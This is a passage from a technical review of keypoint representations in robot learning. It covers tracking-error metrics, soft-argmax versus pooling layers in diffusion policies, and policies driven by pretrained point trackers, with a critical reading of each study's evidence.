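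$$\hat{z} = Az + b$$

Here $z$ is the keypoint's position, $b$ shifts it, and $A$, a two-by-two matrix, can stretch, rotate or mirror its path. The six numbers in $A$ and $b$ are the same for every frame. The researchers fit them by least squares to bring the corrected keypoint as close as possible to the object, using frames that were not used to train the autoencoder. The correction is approximate because the gap in the image between the cube's corner and its centre changes as the cube turns or moves away from the camera.

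The tracking error of keypoint $n$ for object $k$ is the squared distance between the corrected keypoint and the object's true position $x_k$, added up over the $T$ frames of a run:

$$e_{n,k} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{z}_n^t - x_k^t \rVert^2$$

In a one-dimensional example, an object moves through columns 10, 20 and 30, and we fit the correction to those three frames.

| Keypoint's columns | What the keypoint does | Error before correction | Error after correction |
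|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 23, 33 | Stays three columns to the right of the object | 27 | 0 |
| 15, 20, 25 | Moves half as far as the object | 50 | 0 |
| 20, 20, 20 | Never moves | 200 | 200 |
| 10, 20, 12 | Follows the object, then jumps to something else | 324 | 193 |

The keypoint in the bottom row lies exactly on the object in two of the three frames, so it would look like the best of the four if a paper showed only those two frames. But its corrected error is barely lower than that of the keypoint that never moves.

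The correction also removes the soft-argmax's bias towards the centre of the map. In the earlier example with a row of five positions and a temperature of 1, stretching the keypoint's path by about 9 per cent puts it exactly on the object.

For each object, Cramer and colleagues keep only the keypoint with the smallest error and count the object as tracked if that error is below a threshold. A network's tracking capability is the share of objects it tracks, so a network that tracks two objects out of three scores 0.67.

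They write that earlier measures could not judge keypoints over whole runs or show whether every important object had one. This is a little unfair to Kulkarni and colleagues, whose test of Transporter compared whole paths and computed recall. But that test did not correct for a keypoint on a corner, and compensated with a generous distance tolerance.

### Twenty-four runs of each design

In the test task, a simulated robot arm pushed a green cube to a target, a blue square on the table. The third object was the gripper tip. The threshold was 0.015 for the cube and the target and 0.1 for the gripper tip, on the reasoning that a keypoint on a larger object can be further from its centre.

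Cramer and colleagues compared the 2015 spatial autoencoder with the 2018 design by Jakab and colleagues, which they call KeyNet, and with a simple design of their own with either 16 or 32 keypoints. They trained each one 24 times with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.

Errors differed a great deal between designs and between runs of the same design. Among the unmodified designs, KeyNet had the lowest errors and the smallest spread between runs. The 2015 design and the simple design with 16 keypoints had larger errors that varied more.

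The researchers also tracked the errors during training. In the simple design with 32 keypoints, the error for the cube dropped suddenly in every run, when the network learned to track it. The target is smaller and rarely moves, and its error dropped in only a few runs. The error for the gripper tip declined slowly instead. The gripper covers many pixels, so the network starts to reconstruct it early, but in most runs no keypoint consistently followed its tip.

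Cramer and colleagues then made three changes to KeyNet. They borrowed the 2015 system's penalty on changes in a keypoint's velocity. They made the width of the decoder's input blobs a learned parameter, and they added a learned background image to the decoder's output so that the keypoints no longer had to help reconstruct the table. KeyNet's average tracking capability rose from 0.681 to 0.986.

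With 24 runs and three objects there are 72 chances to track something, so the published averages convert into counts:

| | KeyNet | KeyNet with the three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper tip | 4 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cube and target together | 45 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| All three objects | 49 of 72 | 71 of 72 |

Nineteen of the 22 additional successes were on the gripper tip. This makes the improvement less useful in practice, since a real robot can usually calculate its gripper's position from its joint angles. But near-perfect results over 24 seeds are good evidence that an autoencoder can learn to track objects reliably without labels, at least in an uncluttered simulated scene.

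A single trained network can also be misleading. By these counts, someone who trained the original KeyNet once would have had a one in six chance of getting a keypoint that followed the gripper tip. If she then published a picture of that keypoint, another researcher running the same code with a new seed would probably not get the same result.

The gripper count depends more on the choice of threshold than the other counts do. When an error drops suddenly, any threshold between the levels before and after the drop gives the same count, but when the error declines slowly, the count changes with the threshold. Cramer and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, guided by the error at which an object began to appear in the rebuilt image.

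### Learning to push with the keypoints

To test whether tracking predicts success at the task, the researchers trained two agents on each of five trained networks from each of four designs. The agents learned by trial and error, with a reward of −1 for every step until the cube reached the target. In one version the agents received only the keypoints as input, while in another they also received the gripper's true 3D position and velocity.

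Agents generally succeeded more often when their keypoints tracked the objects better. Those using the modified KeyNet did best, while those using the 2015 design, which tracked neither the cube nor the target, made no progress in either version. When agents also received the gripper's position, those using the modified KeyNet ended with a success rate close to 100 per cent. They did about as well as agents that received the simulator's full description of the scene, and learned faster.

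Agents given the true image positions of the three objects also learned fast, but with the gripper's position added they finished slightly below the agents with learned keypoints. Perhaps several of the 30 keypoints can fall on the cube and show its orientation, which a single true position can't.

The most informative comparison is between two designs in the middle of the ranking, the simple one with 32 keypoints and a version of the simple one with the three changes. They tracked about equally well overall, but the 32-keypoint design tracked the target better and the modified design tracked the gripper better. When keypoints were the only input, agents using the modified design did better, because an agent can't push anything if it can't locate its gripper. When the agents also received the gripper's position, those using the 32-keypoint design did better, because they could locate the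 target more often.

This reversal is better evidence than the overall ranking, which rests on four designs and one task, because it connects each failure to a particular object the network had not tracked. It also means that the average over objects can mislead, so anyone choosing a network for a task should look at the scores for the objects the task involves.

### Why the 2015 design failed in this test

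Finn and colleagues had used their autoencoder to push a real Lego block to within a centimetre of its goal, so it is surprising that the same design achieved nothing in simulation. The two experiments differed in several ways, some of which could affect tracking and others only control.

Finn and colleagues discarded unreliable keypoints and smoothed the rest with a Kalman filter, while the simulated agents received all 16 unfiltered. This difference might well explain why the agents failed, because the 2015 robot also failed when its controller received all 16. But it can't explain the poor tracking, because the tracking error already uses the best keypoint for each object, so discarding the others would not change it. Smoothing can reduce jitter, but it can't make a keypoint follow the cube if none already does.

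Pretrained filters are a likelier cause. Finn and colleagues took their first-layer filters from a network trained on ImageNet. Those filters would already have responded to edges and patches of colour, whereas an autoencoder that starts from random filters has to learn to detect these from pictures of one simulated table.

The lego task also required less of the keypoints. The researchers put the block back in the same place before every attempt, and its goal was always 30 cm to the left. A keypoint only had to change in some regular way as the block strayed slightly from its usual path, and the controller's linear formula for that moment could compensate for other differences between the keypoint's position and the block's. In the simulated task, the cube and the target start in different places each time, and Cramer and colleagues fit one correction to all the paths, so a keypoint that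 was good enough for the lego controller could still fail their test.

The 2015 keypoints also didn't have to find a target, because the goal images fixed where they should end up. The simulated agents had to locate a small blue square that seldom moves, which is hard for an autoencoder trained mostly on what changes to learn. The agents also had less feedback to learn from, because their reward stayed at −1 until the cube reached the target, whereas the lego controller's cost function fell steadily as the gripper and the keypoints approached their goals.

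The results are compatible. Finn and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen keypoints can guide a controller along one path, and the later experiment showed that training such an autoencoder does not reliably produce a keypoint for each object. Neither settles whether the 2015 keypoints followed the lego block. One could test this by rebuilding the lego task in a simulator and adding the ImageNet filters, the smoothing and the pruning one at a time.

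### What a good score leaves open

A keypoint can have a tracking error of zero without ever lying on the object. On the map of 109 by 109 positions described earlier, a single pixel with an activation of 4 has so little weight that the keypoint moves only 0.45 per cent as far as the pixel does. If the pixel crosses 50 columns, the keypoint shifts by less than a quarter of a column. The tracking error is still zero, because stretching the keypoint's path by a factor of about 220 reproduces the pixel's path exactly.

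A later layer can do the same multiplication, so for control it is reasonable to say the object is tracked. But a person looking at the image would see a dot stuck in the middle. Reporting $A$ and $b$ with each error would reveal such cases. If $A$ hardly changes the path and $b$ is smaller than the object, the dot is on the object or close to it.

Picking out the best keypoint also requires the object's true positions, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. Someone inspecting a network with 30 keypoints might know that one of them probably follows the cube, but not which one. She could mark the cube by hand in some frames and run the test on those, and the result would stay valid for that network as long as nobody retrained it and the scene stayed similar. She would need to mark many frames. Three would supply only six coordinates, and the correction has six adjustable numbers, so almost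 any keypoint that moves would fit them perfectly.

*SelfGeo* (2024), on finding keypoints on 3D shapes that bend, scores every keypoint rather than picking out the best. It starts from each keypoint's place on the surface in the first frame and uses a true map between frames to work out where that place has moved. The score is the percentage of keypoints in later frames that lie within a set distance of where they should be. This requires even more ground truth, because the map must show where every point on the surface goes.

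A threshold of 0.015 set for one task is also hard to reuse for another, because the tracking error is a sum over frames and roughly doubles when a run is twice as long.

### Keypoint training since 2024

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently repeated the Aachen experiment on other tasks. Researchers who match photographs of the same scene do measure how consistent keypoints are over time. *From Pairs to Sequences* (2026) scores this consistency on recorded car journeys, and finds that training on sequences of frames works better than training on pairs. However, those keypoints only have to be spots that a program can find again, and no particular object needs to have one.

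Some recent robotics systems make consistency part of the training. *KEYGEN* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects keypoints in a cloud of 3D points measured by depth cameras. Each keypoint is a weighted average of the points in the cloud, with weights that add up to one. The soft-argmax is calculated the same way in two dimensions, and this version has the same weakness, because the average of points all around a mug's wall lies in the empty space inside. Training therefore includes a penalty that pulls the keypoints towards the surface. A second penalty increases with the distance between a keypoint's positions in two partial scans of the same object.

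Cao and colleagues judge the result by how often a robot succeeds with mugs, knives and bowls that were not in its demonstrations. But their policy receives the whole point cloud along with the keypoints, so its success is only indirect evidence that the keypoints stay where they should.

The number of training demonstrations might explain why results with the soft-argmax vary so much. In *GAP*, Buoso, Protopapa and colleagues (2026) attach a soft-argmax to a large vision network with fixed weights and train a policy to imitate demonstrations. They observe that the keypoints settle on particular objects and follow them when there are 200 or more demonstrations, but tend to settle on conspicuous, irrelevant things such as the texture of the table when there are 50 or fewer. Their explanation is that errors in the robot's actions provide only weak guidance about where a keypoint belongs.

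To fix this, they first train the keypoints on simulated recordings of a robot lifting a cube, in which the simulator marks each object's pixels. This training pulls the average position of a group of keypoints towards the object's centre, spreads the group to suit the object's size, and penalises any two keypoints that are closer together than a set distance. The distance penalty has the largest weight, so if a small cube lacks room for all its keypoints at that spacing, some could end up beside it. They then continue training the keypoints on the real task, without the marked pixels.

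With 30 demonstrations of fitting a square nut onto a peg, the extra training raised the success rate from 23 to 37 per cent. When Buoso and colleagues instead trained the same layer to help imitate the cube-lifting robot, the success rate was only 19 per cent, so the benefit didn't come merely from more data. With 100 demonstrations, the success rate was 68 per cent with the extra training and 64 per cent without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

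That pattern fits the claim that keypoints find objects by themselves when there are enough demonstrations. It also fits the possibility that more demonstrations teach a policy to make better use of poor keypoints. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and the only evidence about the keypoints themselves is the researchers' observations and some example pictures. The marked pixels already give the centre of every object in the simulator, so Buoso and colleagues could compute the tracking error for 15, 50 and 200 demonstrations with little extra work.

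## Comparing locations with feature strengths in the same robot policy

One can test whether locations make a better input than feature strengths by training the same policy several times and changing only the step that turns activation maps into numbers. In the 2015 lego experiment, the autoencoders differed in other ways too. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, which Xiangyu Chen, Yuxuan Hu and two colleagues at Nanyang Technological University published in June 2026, comes much closer to changing only that step.

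The Nanyang researchers used diffusion-type policies, which learn from demonstrations. During training, a program adds random noise to the demonstrated movements, and a network learns to identify the noise using the camera image. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a short sequence of movements remains. The researchers tried three versions, which were Diffusion Policy (100 steps), flow matching (10 steps) and MeanFlow (one step).

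### Four ways to pool the same maps

Every version of the policy received its visual input from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, which the researchers trained from random weights. It reduces an image of 84 by 84 pixels to 512 activation maps of 3 by 3 positions each. The researchers then applied a soft-argmax, average pooling or max pooling, or passed on all 4,608 activations without pooling. The policies learned three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The table gives success rates averaged over the tasks and three training runs.

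| Pooling step | Numbers passed on | Diffusion Policy | Flow matching | MeanFlow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-argmax | 64 | 89.7% | 88.7% | 91.6% | 90.0% |
| Average pooling | 512 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 81.1% |
| Max pooling | 512 | 68.4% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| None | 4,608 | 68.2% | 78.2% | 65.8% | 70.7% |

The soft-argmax did best with every version of the policy, but its average lead of 8.9 points over average pooling comes mostly from Diffusion Policy, where the gap is 18.8 points. With flow matching, the gap is only 2.7 points.

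The code with the most numbers did worst, and the researchers conclude that the structure of a code matters more than its size. A sceptic might call that conclusion hasty, because the averages also fall steadily as the codes get larger.

A small code may simply be easier to learn from when there are few demonstrations. The lego experiment had the same problem. A better control would mix the 512 maps into 64 with learned weights and then average each one, giving 64 feature strengths to compare with the 64 coordinates. The researchers report no such policy.

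Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), at another laboratory, found a smaller advantage for the soft-argmax in *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies*. They trained Diffusion Policy on six other simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, starting from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The soft-argmax beat average pooling on all six tasks, with an average success rate of 35.7 per cent against 30.9 for average pooling.

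They also tested attention pooling, which averages the features with learned weights that favour some places over others. It passes on feature strengths, not coordinates. The version from *Attentive Feature Aggregation* scored 36.0 per cent, about the same as the soft-argmax. Their own version, FocusPool, scored 52.7 per cent. It uses the robot gripper's position to decide which parts of the image to favour, and attaches a code for position to each feature before averaging. So part of the benefit may come from ignoring the rest of the picture, which a policy can do without reducing its input to points.

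Experiments with pretrained networks whose weights stay fixed have had mixed results. In *The Temporal Trap* (2025), the soft-argmax did better on average than two kinds of attention pooling. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* reports that the soft-argmax helped slightly in familiar scenes but did poorly when the scene's appearance changed.

### A task that needs precision

The Nanyang researchers also tried ToolHang, in which the robot has to grasp, align and insert parts and then hang a tool. The soft-argmax came last among the four standard choices on this task. The success percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 150, the number of attempts the researchers give for two other tests of ToolHang.

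| Pooling step | Numbers passed on | Success rate | Successes in 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-argmax | 64 | 4.7% | 7 |
| Average pooling | 512 | 7.3% | 11 |
| Max pooling | 512 | 8.0% | 12 |
| None | 4,608 | 8.7% | 13 |
| Soft-argmax, last stage of ResNet-18 removed | 64 | 7.3% | 11 |
| Soft-argmax on maps from several stages | 384 | 11.3% | 17 |

They attribute this to the coarse maps. ResNet-18 shrinks its maps in stages, and each cell in the last map corresponds to about 32 pixels of the image in each direction, which is far too coarse for fitting parts together. The bottom two rows support this explanation, since the soft-argmax did better with finer maps.

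The counts are very small, however. If no pooling and the soft-argmax were equally good, a gap as large as 13 against 7 would occur by chance about one time in six, and more often if attempts from the same training run tend to succeed or fail together. The evidence that the soft-argmax lost its lead on ToolHang is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fell behind.

Coarse maps would explain why a layer that keeps some position information loses its lead over average pooling, but not why average pooling does better. Average pooling uses the same 3 by 3 maps and discards position completely.

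Finer maps don't always help either. When Wang and colleagues applied the soft-argmax to maps from different stages of ResNet-18, it worked best on the later, coarser ones. Earlier maps gave noisy keypoints and a lower success rate, probably because early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, which occur all over a picture, and averaging the positions of many edges gives a point that isn't on any of them. Removing one stage, as the Nanyang researchers did, may be a reasonable compromise between fine maps and distinctive patterns.

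The full remedy, PRISM, uses both. It applies extra convolutional layers and a soft-argmax to the maps at several stages. An attention step then uses the keypoints from the coarsest maps to weight those from the finer maps. Over 300 attempts at ToolHang, half with Diffusion Policy and half with flow matching, the average success rate rose from 5.0 to 13.4 per cent, or from 15 successes to about 40. PRISM needed 15.4 per cent more trainable parameters.

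Higher-resolution images also helped. With one camera and images of 240 by 240 pixels, the ordinary soft-argmax averaged about 19 per cent over the three versions of the policy, and PRISM averaged about 35 per cent. PRISM and the ordinary soft-argmax did equally well on two fairly easy tasks with a real robot.

Combining stages also helped average pooling, though it required more parameters, so the benefit isn't specific to locations. It also makes the policy harder to interpret, because PRISM's attention step converts the coordinates into learned weighted sums before passing them to the policy. A person could still draw the keypoints from before that step, but the numbers the policy receives are no longer locations in the image.

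### Saliency maps of the four policies

The Nanyang researchers offer saliency maps as some evidence of what the policies attend to. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. One common way to make one is to calculate how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the output. If a change to a pixel on the can alters the predicted movement 20 times as much as the same change to a pixel on the table, the map shows the can's pixel 20 times as strongly.

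The maps looked cleaner and more concentrated on the objects and the gripper with the soft-argmax than with the other pooling steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the soft-argmax helps the network focus on what matters for the task.

A few pictures can't establish that. A trained policy sees thousands of frames, and readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical. The researchers don't say how they chose them or how they calculated the maps. They could have measured the effect instead. Since a simulator can mark which pixels belong to the can, they could have calculated the share of each map that falls on those pixels, averaged it over many frames and all three training runs, and compared the averages across the four pooling steps.

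Even a typical map doesn't show how the policy uses the marked pixels. We would expect a bright patch over the can whether the policy uses the can's position, its colour or the shadow beside it.

If the maps come from derivatives, the layer's arithmetic may also explain some of the contrast. In the earlier row of five positions with an object at position 5, the derivative of the keypoint is 0.159 at the object and between 0.014 and 0.065 in magnitude elsewhere. Average pooling has a derivative of 0.2 at every position. The same filters could therefore produce a concentrated map with the keypoint layer and a diffuse map with average pooling. This can't be the full explanation, because max pooling has a nonzero derivative at only one position per channel and its maps also looked diffuse.

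### Shuffling the keypoints

In another test, the researchers shuffled the keypoints before passing them to the policy, both during and after training. The policy still received every pair of coordinates, but no information about which channel each pair came from. The average success rate fell from 90.0 to 33.0 per cent.

| Task | Success rate with shuffled keypoints |
|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 69.0% |
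| Fit a nut onto a peg | 27.7% |
| Move a can | 2.3% |

The order of the keypoints must have kept changing, although the paper doesn't say so. A single new order used throughout would have made no difference, because the later layers start from random weights and can learn any order equally easily. When the order keeps changing, a policy can rely only on information that doesn't depend on it, such as the average position of all the keypoints.

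The drop shows that the policy has to distinguish one keypoint from another, because (41, 87) is of little use to a robot that can't tell whether it refers to the can or the gripper. A location bottleneck therefore passes on more than the "where", since each coordinate pair's place in the list identifies which pattern it locates.

If someone inspects a policy by drawing its keypoints as 32 identical dots, the drawing leaves out which channel produced each dot, the same information that the shuffled policy lacked. Numbering or colouring the dots by channel would restore it.

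The test does not show that the keypoints mark real objects. Shuffling 512 average-pooled feature strengths would presumably ruin a policy too, because each position in the list stands for a particular feature. The drop may also overstate how much the policy depended on order, since 32 keypoints have about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders and an ordinary network has to learn to handle all of them. A network that ignores the order of its inputs would make a fairer test.

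The researchers also read the remaining 33 per cent as a sign that shuffled coordinates still hold useful spatial information. To support that, they would need to test a policy with no camera, because policies of this type usually also receive the robot's joint or gripper readings, and those alone might explain some successes at lifting the cube. The results for individual policies are also erratic. With shuffled keypoints, MeanFlow fitted the nut 51 per cent of the time but moved the can only 2 per cent.

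### From 512 channels to 32 keypoints

The paper omits one step in the experiment. Its formula turns each channel into one keypoint, so 512 channels should give 1,024 coordinates, but the policy received 64. The appendix lists dozens of settings but not how the channels were combined.

Commonly used robotics software suggests an answer. robomimic, an open-source library that shares its name with the collection the three tasks come from, has a soft-argmax layer with 32 keypoints and a temperature of 1 by default. LeRobot, another open-source library, contains a small copy of that layer, and its code shows the missing step. Before the softmax, the layer combines the 512 maps into a chosen number of new ones. Each new map has its own set of learned weights, and its value at each position is the weighted sum of the 512 activations there. Thirty-two maps give 32 keypoints, or 64 coordinates, which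 matches the paper.

If the Nanyang researchers used this layer, each keypoint depends on a blend of 512 patterns, some of which may count against it, rather than on one filter's pattern. Finding out what a keypoint responds to would then require studying the whole blend.

There may be a further step after the keypoints. In the example on robomimic's *Models* page, a linear layer mixes the 64 coordinates into 64 new numbers. By default, the library then replaces any negative results with zero. With both steps, all the camera information still passes through keypoints, but the policy receives weighted sums of their coordinates. The Nanyang researchers don't say whether their policies had this layer, and we can't tell from the total of 64 because it would be the same either way.

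### A point on a grid of nine cells

The size of the maps raises a more basic doubt, which none of these papers discusses but which follows from how the layer is computed. The soft-argmax here averages over nine positions, compared with 11,881 in the 2015 robot controller.

LeRobot's code numbers the positions from −1 at one edge of the map to 1 at the other. With three columns, the values are −1, 0 and 1, so the horizontal coordinate of a keypoint reduces to

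$$x = S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{left}}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{left}}$ are the total shares of the right and left columns after the softmax. The vertical coordinate is the same kind of difference between the bottom and top rows. Anything finer than a cell has to come from how strongly the cells respond relative to one another.

Take a single row of three cells, with a temperature of 1 and cells 32 pixels apart.

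| Activations | Keypoint | Shift from the top row |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 4) | 0.486 | none |
| (0, 3, 3) | 0.464 | 0.7 pixels left |
| (0, 4, 3.5) | 0.362 | 4.0 pixels left |

As in the earlier row of five, a shadow can move the keypoint of an object that stays still. Here, reducing the feature strength in one cell from 4 to 3.5 moves the keypoint by nearly a twentieth of the image's width. The coordinate is still an average position, but its exact value depends on relative feature strengths, which the soft-argmax was supposed to leave out.

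It isn't clear where to draw a keypoint on the image. A keypoint of 0.49 belongs at column 62 if −1 and 1 stand for the edges of the image, but at column 58 if they stand for the centres of the outer cells.

The right-hand cell can also respond to something on the left of the picture. According to Wang and colleagues, each cell in the last maps of ResNet-18 can in theory draw on a square 435 pixels wide, while the images in their experiments are only 76 pixels wide. Pixels near a cell's own centre usually influence it most, so some link between cell and place remains, but nothing in the design enforces it. Training could make the right column respond more strongly when a block is red, and the keypoint would then move right for red blocks wherever they stood.

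In the 2015 controller, a sharp peak had to lie where a filter had detected its pattern, and the filter's response there depended on only a small patch of the image. The presence test that Finn and colleagues used does not help here either, because its 3 by 3 window, when centered on the middle cell, covers the whole map, so the values inside it always sum to 1.

The keypoints may still mark objects. A network can learn to vary its activations smoothly as an object moves from one cell to the next, so that the coordinate follows the object closely. Nibali and colleagues got good results this way from maps of 7 by 7 cells. But they trained their network on the labelled positions of people's joints, while the Nanyang policies learned only from demonstrated movements. Those policies could have learned any smooth change in activations that helped predict the movements, even one that didn't match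 an object's position.

So a coordinate from a 3 by 3 grid may give an object's position, but researchers would have to check. The tasks run in a simulator that records the can's true position, so they could compute each keypoint's tracking error without training anything new. They could also repaint the can, as in the leakage test, and see how far the keypoints move.

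## Policies that see only keypoints from a pretrained tracker

Keypoints on a coarse grid are in doubt because they are trained together with the policy, using only demonstrated movements. Some robot builders instead use a large vision model, already trained on many images or videos, to find and track the points. The policy receives only the points' coordinates and the robot's own readings.

Someone first marks points on a reference picture, for example on the heel of a shoe. The vision model computes a descriptor, a list of numbers, for each place in a picture. In a new picture, the program searches for the place whose descriptor is most similar to the heel's. It can repeat the search in every frame, or search once and then hand the point to a tracker, a network that follows given points through a video. The weights of these models stay fixed while the policy learns, so training can't make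 them encode a block's color in a point's position, for example by moving the point one pixel when the block is green.

### Choosing the points with a mask

*ATK* (Zhang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) chooses the points automatically. It scatters candidate points at random over the reference picture and uses pretrained models to track them through recordings of an expert doing the task. The expert is either a person or a simulated controller that knows the true positions of the objects. A policy learns to reproduce the expert's movements from the candidates' coordinates, while a mask removes as many candidates as possible.

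The mask holds one learned score $\ell_i$ for each candidate. At each training step, the program adds a random number $g_i$ to the score, keeps the candidate if the total is above zero, and otherwise replaces its coordinates with zeros. A candidate with a score of 1 stays about 73 per cent of the time. Training then minimises

$$-\log \pi(a \mid m \odot K) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

Here $K$ is the list of coordinates, $m_i$ is 1 for a kept candidate and 0 for a dropped one, and $\pi(a \mid m \odot K)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the expert's action. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.002, a candidate is worth keeping only if it lowers the first term by more than 0.002 on average.

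Like the argmax, a choice between keeping and dropping has no useful derivative. ATK uses a method called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which for a choice between two options amounts to a smooth substitute:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_i + g_i)/\tau}}$$

With a score of 1, a random number of −0.4 and a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the substitute $y_i$ is 0.65 and its derivative with respect to the score is 0.23. The policy still receives exactly 0 or 1, but training uses the derivative of $y_i$ to adjust the score. The selection is fixed once training ends.

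This is a better test of a keypoint than the 2015 pruning rule, which would have accepted a sharp point on a fixed corner of the table. A corner that never moves doesn't help predict the expert's actions, so the penalty removes it. The penalty also tends to remove points that the tracker follows badly, because coordinates that jump around are poor predictors.

An inspector can list and draw the selected points. In a scene with a clock, for example, ATK chose different points for pressing the button than for turning the hand. But a missing point doesn't mean the policy ignores that part of the scene. Two points on the same pan handle give nearly the same information, so the penalty favours dropping one.

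### Changed backgrounds, objects and lighting

Zhang and colleagues tested ATK on two real robots. One had learned from a simulated expert to pick up toy sushi, lift a glass pot by its tip, press a clock's button and turn its hand. The other had learned from 30 to 80 human demonstrations per task to hang a blanket, fold a towel, put a toy grape in an oven and fill a pan. Each robot made 20 attempts per task under each condition. The labels suggest that each condition added a change to the ones before it. These are averages over the four tasks in each group:

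| Training and input | New positions | New background | Distracting objects | Coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert, ATK keypoints | 75% | 71% | 59% | 54% |
| Simulated expert, colour images | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated expert, depth images | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Human expert, ATK keypoints | 81% | 80% | 74% | 55% |
| Human expert, colour images | 43% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Human expert, depth images | 21% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

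The image policies weren't trained on the new backgrounds or lighting, so their failure isn't surprising. The keypoint policies weren't either, but their vision models had been trained on far more varied images. The comparison is therefore between two whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of reducing an image to keypoints.

The choice of points mattered a great deal. In the human-expert tasks, a policy that received all the candidate points had a success rate of at most 10 per cent on each task, and one that received as many points as ATK, but chosen at random, never succeeded. The lego controller of 2015 had also failed when it received every keypoint.

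GPT-4 also chose points from a picture and a description of the task. For the grape task, it listed four points: two on the grape, one inside the oven and one on the oven's handle. A person might well have approved this list, but the robot failed in all 80 attempts. The coordinates may not have matched their labels, which drawing the points on the picture would have revealed. Otherwise, the set lacked something the policy needed, which is much harder to detect.

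### Two thousand trials with hand-picked points

Lips, Moletta and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage in a larger study, *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning*, with over 2,000 trials on two real robots. They marked three to six points per object by hand and used a depth camera to convert each image position to a 3D position. From 50 demonstrations per task, the policies learned to place a shoe, a mug and a computer mouse, pick up a pen, and tilt a bottle over a cup.

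They compared three ways of finding the points. Image matching searches the whole picture in every frame. Instance matching first outlines each object and searches only inside the outlines. Tracking searches once and then follows the points. Each percentage below comes from 50 trials, and each overall figure from 150.

| What the policy received | Familiar conditions | New objects | New background and clutter | Overall |
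|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 74% | 56% | 10% | 47% |
| Depth maps and object outlines (S²-diffusion) | 80% | 74% | 66% | 73% |
| Keypoints, image matching | 88% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| Keypoints, instance matching | 76% | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Keypoints, tracking | 76% | 74% | 74% | 75% |

Most of the gap between keypoints and colour images comes from the changed scenes. The image policy's use of average pooling may also have hurt it, since average pooling did worse than soft-argmax in the comparisons described earlier, but that could hardly explain a score of 10 per cent.

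S²-diffusion, whose depth maps and outlines also discard colour, matched the keypoint policy's success rate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing appearance, whatever form the remaining information takes. Keypoints are still useful to someone who wants to check the policy, because a few points are easier to read than a depth map and didn't lower the success rate here. The study kept the lighting constant, so it can't confirm ATK's results under coloured light.

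Several design choices made little difference. For example, the policy succeeded in 51 of 60 trials whether it received the coordinates directly or after a transformer had processed them. Adding random noise and shifts to the training data mattered more, raising success from 42 to 77 per cent on two tasks.

Adding similarity scores to each keypoint's coordinates had the largest effect, reducing successes from 51 to 4 out of 60. The scores measured how similar the keypoint's descriptor was to those of all the marked points, and might have helped the policy detect when a point was hidden or wrongly matched. Lips and colleagues suspect that the network memorised the scores, which were easier to learn than randomly shifted coordinates. The scores were also poorly calibrated across points and scenes, so they can't simply replace the presence test that Finn and colleagues used.

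Large rotations also hurt the keypoint policies. The main experiments turned objects by at most 30 degrees from their usual orientation. When the pen and mouse could face any direction, and the gripper had to approach from the correct side, success fell from 77 to 35 per cent for image matching and from 67 to 48 for tracking. The colour-image policy fell only from 52 to 47. Excluding the changed scenes, where it nearly always failed, the colour-image policy succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 45 for image matching and 48 for tracking. Lips and colleagues attribute the keypoint policies' difficulty to the pretrained descriptors, which work poorly under large rotations.

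### Two shoes on one table

When two similar shoes are in view, a soft-argmax channel may put its keypoint between them. A search for the best match picks a single place, but all the points may land on the same shoe. The study handled this differently for each method. For image matching, it added a second reference picture with its own marked points. For instance matching, it outlined the two most likely objects, searched inside each outline, and filled the unused keypoint slots with zeros if there was only one object. The tracker followed points from both objects.

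The robot then had to place two shoes or pick up two pens, with half a point for each object it handled correctly. Image matching scored 63 per cent, instance matching 61 and tracking 52, compared with 48 for colour images and 58 for S²-diffusion. The uncertainty ranges all overlap.

Image matching may have done well by luck, because its points tended to land on the most prominent object, which was usually the one closest to the camera, and the demonstrations had always started with that object. Instance matching sometimes mistook part of the scene for a second shoe. The tracker sometimes jumped from one object to the other when they crossed in front of the camera, and the policy then no longer received the location of one of them.

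### Tracker or policy?

Someone diagnosing a failed run can draw the keypoints on each frame. If the points have slid off the object, the tracker has made an error. If they are in the right places and the arm still misses, the problem is probably the policy or the choice of points.

Zhang and colleagues don't sort ATK's failures this way. They say that flashing lights or hidden objects can disrupt tracking, but give no count. Their results still allow a partial diagnosis. Coloured light can affect the policy only by changing the keypoint coordinates, because the policy gets no other information from the image. On the towel task, successes fell from 20 in 20 to 14 in 20 under coloured light. Some of that drop might be chance, but any real effect of the light must have come through the vision models. The effect of distracting objects is harder to attribute because they can also get in the arm's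 way.

Lips and colleagues went further, though informally, and provide the best example in either study of readable keypoints helping someone repair a policy. When their two-object policies first did very badly, they saw that the keypoints were reasonably accurate and looked for the fault in the policy. Its transformer averaged the information from all the points into one list of numbers, which probably diluted each point's contribution as the number of points grew. Changing that step raised the score on the two-shoe task from 2 to 8 out of 10.

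The policy's most common failure was a poor grasp, which happened even when the keypoints looked accurate. The paper takes this as a sign that the policy had not generalised well enough. Depth errors may also have caused some of these failures, since a keypoint can sit exactly on a mug in the image while the depth camera places it a centimetre too far away. The paper reports that the cameras were precise enough for its tasks, but does not count how many failures came from each cause.

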